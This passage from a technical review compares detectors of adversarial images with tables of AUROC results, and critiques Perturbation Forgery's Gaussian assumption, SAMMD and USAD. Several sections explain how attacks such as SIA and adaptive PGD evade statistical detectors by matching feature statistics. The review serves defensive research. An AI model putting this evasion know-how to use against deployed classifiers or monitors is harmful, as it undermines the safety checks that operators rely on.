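$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,s_j)\;-\;\frac2n\sum_i k(s,s_i)\;+\;k(s,s)$$

The first term is the same for every suspect image, and with a Gaussian kernel the last is always 1, so only the middle term affects the ranking. It is large when $s$ lies close to many of the clean lists. With this kernel, EPS-AD works like kernel density, but it uses a diffusion model's gradients instead of the classifier's features and ignores the label. By the earlier argument about typical images and typical class members, it would therefore miss an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

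The averaging is slow. EPS-AD took 397 seconds for 100 images, SPAD 4.6 and Perturbation Forgery 4.9.

### Results on ImageNet photographs

Wang, Li and colleagues used 100 of ImageNet's thousand classes and limited each colour value to a change of 4/255, except in attacks that have no such limit. They began with nine perturbation attacks and made 1,000 images with each. MIM is BIM with momentum, AutoAttack runs several attacks together, and most of the others are variants meant to transfer better between classifiers. These are the AUROCs:

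| Attack | LID | LiBRe | SPAD | EPS-AD | Perturbation Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.978 | 0.926 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| PGD | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| RFGSM | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| DIM | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| MIM | 0.915 | 0.873 | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| NIM | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| VNIM | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
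| SNIM | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| AutoAttack | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

EPS-AD does best on seven of the nine. On CIFAR-10, it scores at least 0.9998 against every attack, and SPAD and Perturbation Forgery both exceed 0.99.

For the five attacks based on generative models, Wang, Li and colleagues dropped LID and LiBRe and added four detectors of generated images, which look for traces of a generator and not of an attack. The MIM column repeats the earlier figures as a baseline:

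| Detector | MIM | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | 0.992 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.470 | 0.151 |
| SPAD | 0.982 | 0.939 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.888 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| CNN-Detection | not tested | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.396 | 0.526 |
| LGrad | not tested | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.607 | 0.559 | 0.584 |
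| Universal-Detector | not tested | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| DIRE | not tested | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.914 |

Compared with MIM, the detectors of adversarial images lose this much AUROC:

| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SPAD | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

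All three detectors do worse on each of these attacks than on MIM, and they do worst on the diffusion attacks. How much their performance drops depends far more on the detector than on the attack. EPS-AD falls from nearly the best to the worst, while SPAD still ranks a Diff-PGD image above a clean one 89% of the time.

A small drop in AUROC near the top of the scale can let many more attacks through. If the scores of clean and adversarial images both followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch about 97% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, while one with an AUROC of 0.922 would catch about 64%.

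Perturbation Forgery's lead over the next-best detector on each of the two diffusion attacks could be due to chance. It beats Universal-Detector by 0.002 on Diff-Attack and DIRE by 0.008 on Diff-PGD, but with 1,000 images of each kind, an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.006. Some scores are also identical to four decimal places. Perturbation Forgery has 0.9223 on both diffusion attacks, and DIRE has 0.9097 on both TTP and Diff-Attack. These may be coincidences or copying errors.

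Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that DIRE holds up because it measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image, which should reveal images that a diffusion model made. That can't explain its results on CDA, TTP and M3D, which use no diffusion model but give almost the same AUROC as the diffusion attacks. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), PGD aimed at DIRE itself reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

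The tables don't show how often each attack fooled the classifier at these settings. Images that fail to fool it are not adversarial, so a detector may be less likely to flag them. The missing rates matter most for TTP and M3D, which succeed only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label.

### Why EPS-AD prefers Diff-PGD's images to photographs

EPS-AD's AUROC of 0.151 is much stranger than 0.5, which is chance level. In 85% of pairs, EPS-AD scores the clean photograph as more suspicious than the adversarial image.

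The way Diff-PGD works probably explains this result. It produces its cleaned image with a diffusion model that removes whatever looks like noise, including the grain, compression marks and other irregularities found in real photographs. A detector that uses a similar diffusion model to measure how typical an image is may therefore score the cleaned image as more typical than an untouched photograph. Wang, Li and colleagues do not specify whether they tested the cleaned image or the noisier one, but the cleaned one would fit this result better.

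A single number in place of the long EPS list shows how this could happen. Suppose that it varies among clean photographs like a normal variable around 0, and that for attack images it varies around the same centre but only a quarter as widely. A random attack image will then lie further from the centre than a random photograph with probability

$$\frac2\pi\arctan\frac14\approx0.16$$

which is close to the AUROC that EPS-AD achieved. Images near the centre are also, on average, more similar to the clean ones than the clean ones are to each other, so the MMD is low. House numbers "sit inside" the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs in much the same way, as Nalisnick and colleagues found.

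The inverted ranking means that Diff-PGD's images are clearly distinguishable from clean data. Reversing the order of the scores would turn the AUROC of 0.151 into 0.849, which requires a total variation distance of at least 0.45 by the limit given earlier. The defender can't just reverse the detector, because it would then pass PGD images. A two-sided test, like the typicality test, could flag images that are either too typical or not typical enough. Diff-Attack would remain a problem if its scores are spread much like those of clean images, as its AUROC of 0.470 may indicate.

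A two-sided test might also flag harmless photographs that software has denoised, as many phones do automatically. The benchmark doesn't include photographs that went through SDEdit without an attack. Such a control would show whether any of the detectors recognise the attack or only the smoothing. Dolatabadi and colleagues included noisy but harmless images in their test of AdvFlow for a similar reason.

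### Results on faces

The benchmark also covers attacks on ArcFace, a face-recognition network. TIPIM is a perturbation attack. Adv-Sticker, Adv-Glasses and Adv-Mask are physical attacks, in which a person wears a printed pattern. Two attacks use GANs: Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN add make-up to a portrait so that the network takes the wearer for someone else. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | TIPIM | Adv-Sticker | Adv-Glasses | Adv-Mask | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
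|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.697 | 0.510 | 0.647 | 0.532 | not tested | not tested |
| LiBRe | 0.535 | 0.974 | 0.814 | 0.999 | not tested | not tested |
| EPS-AD | 0.965 | 0.946 | 0.926 | 0.958 | not tested | not tested |
| SPAD | 0.926 | 0.998 | 0.924 | 0.986 | 0.966 | 0.897 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| Face-forgery detector of He and colleagues | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.525 | 0.882 |
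| Face-forgery detector of Luo and colleagues | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.618 | 0.651 |
| ODIN | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.633 | 0.697 |

SPAD detects the GAN-based Adv-Makeup better than it detects TIPIM, so using a GAN does not always make an attack harder to detect. SPAD was designed for faces, which may help. The two face-forgery detectors look for signs that software has created or swapped a face. Make-up added to a real portrait leaves few such signs, although one of the detectors does fairly well on AMT-GAN.

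The benchmark has no results for LID or LiBRe on either GAN attack, so it contains no evidence on how they handle generative models. Their results on TIPIM show how much a change in image subject can matter. Neither MIM nor TIPIM uses a generative model, yet LID falls from 0.915 on MIM with ImageNet images to 0.697 on TIPIM with faces, and LiBRe falls from 0.873 to 0.535. LiBRe's drop of 0.34 is larger than EPS-AD's drop on either TTP or M3D.

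### How Perturbation Forgery works

Perturbation Forgery trains a network to tell clean photographs from copies with artificial noise. It needs examples from only one real attack, FGSM, and none from the attacks in the tests. The training works as follows:

1. Attack 1,000 photographs with FGSM and subtract the originals, which leaves 1,000 samples of adversarial noise.
2. Treat the samples as draws from a multivariate normal distribution and estimate its mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$.
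3. For each batch $i$ of training images, shift the distribution at random:

$$\hat\mu_i=\hat\mu+\alpha_i m_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma_i=\hat\Sigma+\beta_i V_i$$

4. Draw noise from the shifted distribution and add it to half of the photographs in the batch, but only at selected pixels.
5. Train the network to tell the altered half from the clean half.

In the third step, $m_i$ and $V_i$ consist of normally distributed random numbers, $\alpha_i$ is a random number between −3 and 3, and $\beta_i$ is a random number between 0 and 0.005. The noise therefore differs slightly in every batch, so the network can't memorise a single pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues had encountered such memorisation when they trained on noisy images as outliers.

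The selected pixels are meant to imitate the uneven noise of generative attacks. A saliency model marks the most eye-catching part of the photograph, and Grad-CAM marks the parts that most influence a classifier's decision. The Sobel operator, a standard edge finder, marks fine detail. If $S$, $C$ and $E$ are the three sets of marked pixels, the altered photograph is

$$\hat x=x+\hat\eta\odot\mathrm{Mask},\qquad \mathrm{Mask}=(S\cup C)\cap E$$

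where $\hat\eta$ is the noise. In the photograph of the dog, the noise would fall on the strands of fur and the outline of the ears, and leave the sky alone.

Leaving out one part of the mask at a time shows which part matters:

| Training | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mask | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| Without saliency | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
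| Without Grad-CAM | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.926 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Without edges | 0.987 | 0.724 | 0.698 | 0.523 | 0.555 |

Removing either saliency or Grad-CAM barely weakens the detector, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to the two marking somewhat complementary regions. Without the edge finder, the detector is close to guessing on both diffusion attacks. Its detection of CDA is unaffected, which fits the observation that CDA's noise covers more of the picture.

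Wang, Li and colleagues set the parameters by trial and error, and found that the Grad-CAM and edge thresholds strongly affect the results on M3D and Diff-PGD. Although the training images contain no examples of these attacks, the detector was tuned to them to some extent if the thresholds were chosen using results against them. Its AUROC on a new generative attack could then be lower. The strength of the FGSM noise used in training also matters, since a detector trained on weak noise also caught stronger attacks, while one trained on strong noise tended to miss weaker ones.

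### The Gaussian assumption and the covering argument

In a theoretical argument for the method, Wang, Li and colleagues assume that adversarial noise follows a normal distribution. They conclude that varying the noise of one attack produces a family of distributions that covers the noise of every attack. A network that learns to recognise the whole family should then recognise attacks it was not trained on.

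The assumption that the noise is normally distributed fails for FGSM, the attack used to estimate the distribution. FGSM changes every colour value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, except where the result would go past black or white or, rarely, where the gradient is zero. Apart from these exceptions, its noise takes only two values, whereas a normal distribution peaks between them. The theorem uses a normal distribution cut off at $\pm\varepsilon$, which fits no better. Its variance can't exceed $\varepsilon^2/3$, the variance of a uniform distribution over the same interval, whereas the variance of FGSM noise is about $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 4 brightness levels, the two values are about 5.3 and 16.

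The supplement to the conference version, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025), defends the assumption that the noise is normal by arguing that clean data follows a normal distribution, that adversarial images do too because they look like clean data, and that the noise is the difference between the two. But photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and even if they did, the difference between two normal variables need not be normal. For example, let $x$ be a standard normal variable, and let $\hat x$ equal $x$ or $-x$ depending on a coin toss. Both are normal, but their difference is exactly zero half of the time, which never happens with a normal variable unless it is constant.

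The estimate is also rough. On CIFAR-10 the covariance matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, but 1,000 samples can determine variation in at most 999 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the remaining 2,073 or more. Adding a matrix of random numbers also doesn't generally produce a valid covariance matrix. Step 3 is best read as a way to generate varied noise.

The covering argument uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If an attack changes no colour value by more than $\varepsilon$, turning its noise into no noise at all moves nothing further than $\varepsilon$, measured by the largest change to any colour value. By the triangle inequality, the noise distributions $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ of any two such attacks satisfy

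$$W(Q_i,Q_j)\le W(Q_i,0)+W(0,Q_j)\le2\varepsilon$$

where 0 stands for no noise. This is correct, but it uses nothing about attacks. The same bound holds for faint camera grain, for light compression and for no noise at all. A ball around FGSM's noise with a radius just over $2\varepsilon$ does contain the noise of every attack within the limit, but it contains clean images too. No detector can separate everything in the ball from clean data.

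Closeness of this kind also does not guarantee that a detector will generalise. If its average score rises by 1 from clean images to FGSM images, which are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, the score must be able to change by at least $1/\varepsilon$ per unit of distance. Another attack's images may be as far as $2\varepsilon$ from the FGSM images, so at that rate their average score could differ by 2, enough to fall back to the level of clean images. The argument does not apply to Diff-Attack, which has no pixel limit.

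The mask experiment also suggests that the covering does not explain the detector's success. Training without the edge finder uses the same family of noise distributions, but detection of the diffusion attacks falls almost to chance. The network seems to need noise in the right places. This finding is useful, and Wang, Li and colleagues do call their method heuristic, but it gives no assurance that the detector would catch an attack that puts its changes elsewhere.

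Perturbation Forgery also has no obvious equivalent for images synthesised from scratch, because without a source photograph to subtract, there is no noise whose distribution could be estimated or varied. A network trained on the method's altered photographs could still be run on such images, but the benchmark contains none.

### Attackers who know the detector, and later tests

The five generative attacks (CDA, TTP, M3D, Diff-PGD and Diff-Attack) target a classifier and are not designed to evade the detector. The AUROCs for these attacks are therefore grey-box results, like most of those in the earlier studies. The gradient attacks on ImageNet were white-box only in that the attacker had full access to the classifier.

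An adaptive version of Diff-PGD would need few changes. Diff-PGD already follows a classifier's gradient, and Perturbation Forgery's detector is an ordinary image network, so it has a gradient to follow too. The obvious first test would be to add the detector's score to the loss. Tramèr's reduction is another reason for caution. If a detector caught nearly every possible attack within 4/255 at a low false positive rate, there would also be a classifier, though possibly a slow one, that was right nearly all the time on images changed by up to 2/255. Results on nine fixed attacks can't show that a detector is that robust.

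Nobody appears to have independently repeated the comparison with the same five attacks, although *USAD* (2026), a newer statistical detector, cites Diff-PGD. Some new detectors are still tested without generative attacks. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), for example, trains a GAN's discriminator to sort images into six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patches, changes to texture or material, and geometric distortions. A second stage measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image is flipped, blurred or compressed, and a third uses these measurements to reach a decision and estimate its uncertainty. The system reached an AUROC of 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Every attack in that test came from a category used in training, and none used a generative model.

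The closest independent result concerns network traffic instead of images. *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make attack traffic look more natural and tests it against MANDA, a detector of adversarial inputs. In one comparison, MANDA's detection score fell from 0.917 for PGD to 0.758 for the diffusion version of the same attack. This drop of 0.16 is in the same direction as the benchmark's results and lies between the drops for SPAD and EPS-AD on Diff-PGD. But traffic records have far fewer features than photographs and no visual content to preserve, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about images.

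## Matching the statistics without a generator

An image made with a generative model may evade a detector because it looks natural, or because the statistics the detector computes from it match those of clean images. A good generator tends to achieve both, so experiments with generative attacks rarely separate the two explanations. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, matched the statistics directly, without a generative model. Their statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) adds small perturbations to a batch of photographs. They designed it mainly against tests that examine a whole batch at once, such as SAMMD.

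### SAMMD

SAMMD, short for semantic-aware maximum mean discrepancy, is the test with which Gao and colleagues detected perturbation attacks on CIFAR-10 after the pixel-based test had failed. It compares a clean batch with a suspect one by MMD, using the kernel

$$k(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y)+\epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and $\epsilon_0$ is a number between 0 and 1. SAMMD uses half of the suspect batch to tune $\epsilon_0$ and the widths of the two Gaussians, then tests the other half. It sets the threshold with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by correlated random numbers instead of shuffling the images. The bootstrap keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% even if several images come from one photograph.

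Gao and colleagues also tried to evade their own test by using PGD to lower SAMMD's statistic while raising the classifier's loss. SAMMD still detected the images, and only 61% fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for PGD aimed at the classifier alone. They argued that SAMMD is hard to attack because it retunes its kernel on every new batch, so an attacker can only target a version with fixed settings.

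### The two terms of the objective

SIA starts with photographs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and looks for perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ that minimise

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}_i\big(X_g,\{x_j+\delta_j\}\big)+\sum_{j=1}^m L\big(F(x_j+\delta_j),t_j\big)$$

The first term measures how far the batch's features in layer $i$ are from those of a guide set $X_g$ of clean images. The second is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier $F$ confidently gives each image its target label $t_j$. The guide images have the same predicted labels as the targets, so a photograph altered to be classified as a horse must have features similar to those of clean horse photographs. Kaya and colleagues average the first term over three guide sets so that the batch doesn't overfit to one. The search takes 200 PGD steps on 250 images at a time and changes each colour value by at most 0.03 on a scale from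 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels.

The terms can conflict. Suppose one feature averages 3 for clean images of horses, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier grows more confident in "horse" as the feature rises. The second term alone might push the whole batch to around 6, where there are no clean images of horses. The first term is smallest when the batch has the same spread of values as the clean images, including a few low values at which the classifier may well prefer another label.

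The weight $\gamma$ sets the balance. These are results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the first term summed over all layers:

| $\gamma$ | Images that fooled the classifier | Batches of 300 that SAMMD caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

SAMMD flags up to about 5% of clean batches, so catching 6% of adversarial ones is close to guessing. An attacker with $\gamma=32$ is therefore almost undetectable, with only a slightly lower success rate. Going further makes many more images fail and barely lowers detection.

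### One layer or all of them

SAMMD caught three standard attacks every time with few images. It needed 30 for PGD, 40 for DDN, which looks for the smallest change in Euclidean distance, and 50 for SLIDE, which concentrates its changes in few pixels. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the second-to-last layer, which SAMMD uses, its detection rate was 1% at 100 images. (For figures at 100 images or more, SAMMD had as many attack images again for tuning its kernel.)

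The match did not extend to the rest of the network. Simpler tests, each applying an MMD with a Gaussian kernel to one layer, still detected the batch 80% to 100% of the time on the layers up to the 14th. Matching the 5th layer cut detection there to 3%, but the test on the 14th layer detected the same images every time. For some pairs of layers, such as the 8th and 11th, matching one also defeated the test on the other. Kaya and colleagues suggest that layers with feature maps of the same size extract similar features.

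Matching every layer at once brought the detection rate to between 0% and 3% on each layer, and 97% of the images still fooled the classifier. SAMMD caught fewer than 1% of batches of 100. The attack also worked on two other types of network and on Tiny ImageNet, where 94% to 100% of the images fooled the classifier. SAMMD's highest detection rate was 28%, against one of the CIFAR-10 networks with batches of 300, and it never exceeded 6% on the others.

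A classifier trained on perturbed images was harder to fool, and only 42% of SIA's images did so. SAMMD detected 37% of batches of 300 SIA images, but it detected every batch of PGD images with the same success rate.

The older feature-level attack pairs each photograph with one clean image and tries to copy that image's features. It evades many single-image detectors. But when Kaya and colleagues applied it to all layers, the layer tests caught 78% of batches of 100 on average, and the best test caught every batch. One reason may be that two images can be close in one layer and far apart in another. The distances between photographs of ships and horses had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the 2nd and 5th layers, but only 0.16 between the 2nd and 14th.

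SIA matches only the distribution of the batch, so it doesn't pair an image with a fixed partner. In one example, SIA altered a photograph of a candle to make the classifier label it a bow tie. The nearest clean image was of an orange when compared at the 7th layer, a lampshade at the 12th and a bow tie at the 17th.

### Looking natural or having matching features

These results suggest that SIA succeeds because it matches statistics. The PGD images that SAMMD caught every time had changes of at most 0.02 per colour value, while SIA's limit was 0.03. If closeness to the original photograph decided the outcome, the PGD images should have been harder to detect than SIA's.

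Two further experiments used pictures that visibly differ from clean data. Kaya and colleagues ran a batch test on network features of Tiny ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial snow, and it detected the snow every time with 100 images. After SIA perturbed the photographs, the test detected none of the batches, even with 300 images. SIA changes brightness by only a few levels, which can't remove heavy snow, so a person would still see it.

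They also used pictures of house numbers to attack ReAct, an out-of-distribution detector that caps the size of the classifier's features. At a threshold that passed 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, ReAct passed 19% of the unmodified house numbers and 95% of them after changes of at most 0.01 per colour value. The altered pictures still showed house numbers, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. Hu and Pang's portraits passed as airplanes for much the same reason, because the detectors checked only the classifier's outputs.

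The match holds only for the network that the attacker used. Kaya and colleagues made images on one ResNet-50 and submitted them to a separately trained one without querying it first. The success rate fell from 97% to 46%, and the best layer test caught 84% of batches of 100, compared with 3% on the first network. If SIA's images had followed the distribution of clean photographs, they would have passed the layer tests on any network.

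| Images made on | Tested on | Fooled the second network | Best layer test | Average layer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 46% | 84% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 24% | 89% | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNet | 41% | 94% | 56% |
| VGG-16 | MobileNet | 46% | 99% | 58% |

The best-layer column somewhat overstates how well a defender would do, because the defender doesn't know in advance which layer will work best. On SIA's images, combining the results from all layers by standard methods did no better than the best single layer. PGD images with similar success rates were even easier to detect, and the best-layer test caught every batch of 100.

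Changing the statistic helped less than changing the network. Kaya and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features of each layer to separate the two batches and used its accuracy as the test statistic. This test caught at most 6% of batches, compared with 7% for the best MMD test.

More images helped. Given 2,000 attack images, half for tuning, SAMMD caught 78% of batches with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The best layer test caught only 27% of batches of 1,000, with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The remaining difference between SIA's images and clean ones is therefore real, as Grosse and colleagues argued it must be. But SAMMD needed far more images to find it than the 30 to 50 that were enough to detect standard attacks.

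### Single-image detectors

Kaya and colleagues gave the images to four single-image detectors without adapting the attack to any of them. The first was kernel density. I-Defender fits a mixture of normal distributions to the features of each class, and the odds test measures how the classifier's scores respond to added noise. JTLA combines nearest-neighbour statistics from many layers. These are the false positive rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the attacks, for which guessing gives 95%:

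| Detector | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Odds test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

Kernel density does no better than guessing. SIA's guide sets come from the predicted class, so comparing an image with that class no longer reveals the misclassification. JTLA's result is weak evidence about SIA because JTLA already performed poorly on PGD, although it did well on DDN. None of the four detectors would have been practical against PGD at this threshold either, since even the best flagged a third of clean images.

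### The record of adaptive tests

SAMMD passed its developers' adaptive test and then failed one designed by other researchers, as many detectors have. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of loss often decided whether an attack on one of the ten detectors they tested succeeded. The most obvious loss could make a detector look far more robust than it was. For example, one detector, a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of C&W images aimed at the original classifier. Direct attacks on the new classifier succeeded every time, with images that were on average only 10% further from the originals.

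Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues returned to the problem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to Kaya and colleagues' summary, many detectors that had passed adaptive tests, including the odds test, still failed when an attacker identified and targeted the defence's main assumption.

Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues (2022), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found that attacks with two goals often overshoot one and do worse on the other as a result. They adjusted the direction of each step so that progress on one goal would not undo progress on the other. The same problem arises in SIA, which handles it more simply by tuning $\gamma$.

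SIA was meant to make adaptive tests easier to standardise, because it works without knowledge of the detector. It defeated five published detectors, three of which had passed adaptive tests by their own developers.

### USAD

*USAD*, from June 2026, is a response from the defenders, and one of its developers also worked on SAMMD. MMD tests lose power on small batches. In one test on network features, the detection rate fell from 91% with 100 images to 59% with 20. To address this, the paper proposes two other statistics.

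Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features of each batch spread. Let $A_P$ be the average similarity of two clean images and $A_Q$ that of two suspect images, measured by a Gaussian kernel on the features. A batch has a wide spread if its images are unlike each other, so the paper measures the spread by $1-A$ and computes

$$\mathrm{VD}=\big((1-A_P)-(1-A_Q)\big)^2=(A_P-A_Q)^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.5 for clean images and 0.7 for suspect ones, for instance, VD is 0.04.

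Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) makes 200 copies of each image with faint random noise and records how the features vary across the copies. It then uses an MMD to compare these patterns of variation between the two batches. PCD is based on the idea that adversarial images tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundaries, where a little noise changes the features more.

USAD combines the two statistics, taking into account how they vary together on clean batches, and sets the threshold by shuffling. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by at most 4/255. The adaptive attack in each row targets the statistic in that row:

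| Statistic | PGD, 10 images | Adaptive, 10 images | PGD, 50 images | Adaptive, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | not tested | 83% | not tested |
| VD | 100% | 19% | 100% | 61% |
| PCD | 49% | 39% | 100% | 91% |
| USAD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

USAD clearly needs fewer images than SAMMD, but how many fewer is uncertain, because SAMMD's detection rate for 50 PGD images is 83% here and 56% in another of the paper's experiments with the same stated settings. Very small changes are harder to detect. On ImageNet, USAD caught 99% of PGD batches of 50 when changes were limited to 4/255, but only 22% when they were limited to 1/255.

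The paper argues that MMD is insensitive to differences in spread, but VD is less independent of MMD than this suggests. A Gaussian kernel represents each distribution by a vector of length at most 1. The average similarity $A$ is the squared length of that vector, and the MMD is the distance between the two vectors. If the lengths are $a$ and $b$, they can differ by no more than this distance, so

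$$\mathrm{VD}=(a^2-b^2)^2=(a-b)^2(a+b)^2\le4\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

An attack that brought the true MMD of these features to zero would therefore also bring VD to zero. VD's advantage is that it needs fewer images to find some differences, but SIA is designed to remove those differences. The bound doesn't cover PCD, which depends on how the features respond to noise.

The adaptive attack was much weaker than SIA in that it took five steps instead of 200. Each step was a fifth of the permitted change, so five were just enough to reach the limit and left little room to change direction. The published objective also has no adjustable weight like $\gamma$. Separate attacks on VD and PCD reduced their detection rates at 10 images to 19% and 39%, yet USAD still caught 82% of batches. The two statistics may be hard to lower together, or five steps may be too few. A longer attack with a tuned weight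 would help decide between these explanations.

The paper's main tests use FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, none of which uses a generative model. Further tests cover sparse changes, transferred images and video. The paper cites Diff-PGD as a reason to distrust detectors based on diffusion models, such as EPS-AD, but doesn't test USAD against it. VD might do better than EPS-AD against Diff-PGD, because VD flags batches whose features vary too little as well as too much. This would help if Diff-PGD's images also look too typical in the classifier's features.

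### What a batch test demands in practice

A batch test needs many images from the same attack in the same batch. Kaya and colleagues note that tests like SAMMD assume that a batch is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. In *USAD*'s experiments with mixed batches of 50 images, the USAD test caught every batch that was 40% clean, but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. VD alone caught 78% of the 80%-clean batches, so combining the statistics can reduce power somewhat. An attacker can also spread images over several accounts, so the defender has to decide which images to test together.

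The defender also needs clean reference images that resemble current traffic. Kaya and colleagues chose reference images with the same mix of predicted labels as the suspect batch, because otherwise a run of harmless horse photographs could trigger an alarm. The snow experiment shows a similar problem. If the reference photographs were taken in summer, the first real snowfall could also trigger an alarm. The USAD paper acknowledges that harmless changes can trigger its test, but reports that attacks remained distinguishable from one such change.

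False alarms also add up. A service that receives a million images a day and tests them in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 1,000 clean batches a day would need further checks.

A defender can look for the adversarial images in a flagged batch by using USAD to rank all the batch's images by how much each contributes to the result, but USAD's guarantee on false alarms covers only whole batches. SAMMD and USAD both need the classifier's internal features, so a customer who sees only a service's answers can't run them.

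Waiting for a full batch is also a problem if the classifier's answers take effect immediately. A shop can hold a thousand uploaded product photographs until the test finishes, but a car has to react to a stop sign at once. A batch test is therefore better suited to checking stored data or detecting a sustained attack than to stopping a single adversarial image.

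## Detectors trained to recognise generated images

SIA and good generators can both produce adversarial images with ordinary statistics, but a defender can also look for marks that a generator leaves on all of its images. This kind of detector doesn't have to identify which images the classifier gets wrong. If it can distinguish a GAN's portraits from photographs, it flags all of the portraits, including those that fool the classifier.

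### Traces of a generator

A Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the frame, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier findings on fake faces in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*. GAN images had much more power in the high frequencies than photographs did, and their spectra often contained regular artefacts. Some GANs also failed to produce very bright or very dark areas.

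One likely source of such patterns is upsampling, in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers. If it copied each pixel into a two-by-two block, every pixel in an odd column would equal its right-hand neighbour, and a detector could catch the image by comparing neighbours. Real generators blend pixels more subtly, but Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a detector called NPR that looks for the same kind of dependence between neighbours.

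Other detectors measure how well a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. DIRE uses the model to turn an image $x$ into noise, turns the noise back into an image $\hat x$, and records the error at every pixel:

$$\phi(x)=|x-\hat x|$$

A diffusion model usually reproduces generated images more closely than photographs, so a classifier can learn to tell the two apart using maps of the reproduction error. A faster method, LaRE², adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well the diffusion model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE skips the diffusion steps. It compresses and restores the image with the autoencoder that many diffusion models use, then applies a threshold to the visible difference between the original and restored images.

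These detectors flag images with a small reconstruction error, whereas Defense-GAN's detector flags those with a large one. They could therefore catch images that Defense-GAN's generator reproduces too well for its own detector to flag.

### Accuracy on recent generators

Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and as many real images of similar subjects. They saved all of them as JPEGs with the same settings, so that the file format couldn't give the answer away. They first ran the published versions of 15 detectors, most of which scored about 50%, the result of guessing. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection, which included all 26 generators, and tested them on the rest. These are some of the results, with those of their own detector, MAFDNet:

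| Detector | Real images flagged, published version | Generated images flagged, published version | Real images flagged, retrained | Generated images flagged, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaDeDa | 0.4% | 1.7% | 14.8% | 81.0% |
| AIDE | 0.7% | 0.1% | 13.9% | 88.2% |
| UnivFD | 45.2% | 50.9% | 22.1% | 79.2% |
| LTD | 3.7% | 3.7% | 23.6% | 97.8% |
| MAFDNet | not applicable | not applicable | 10.3% | 87.3% |

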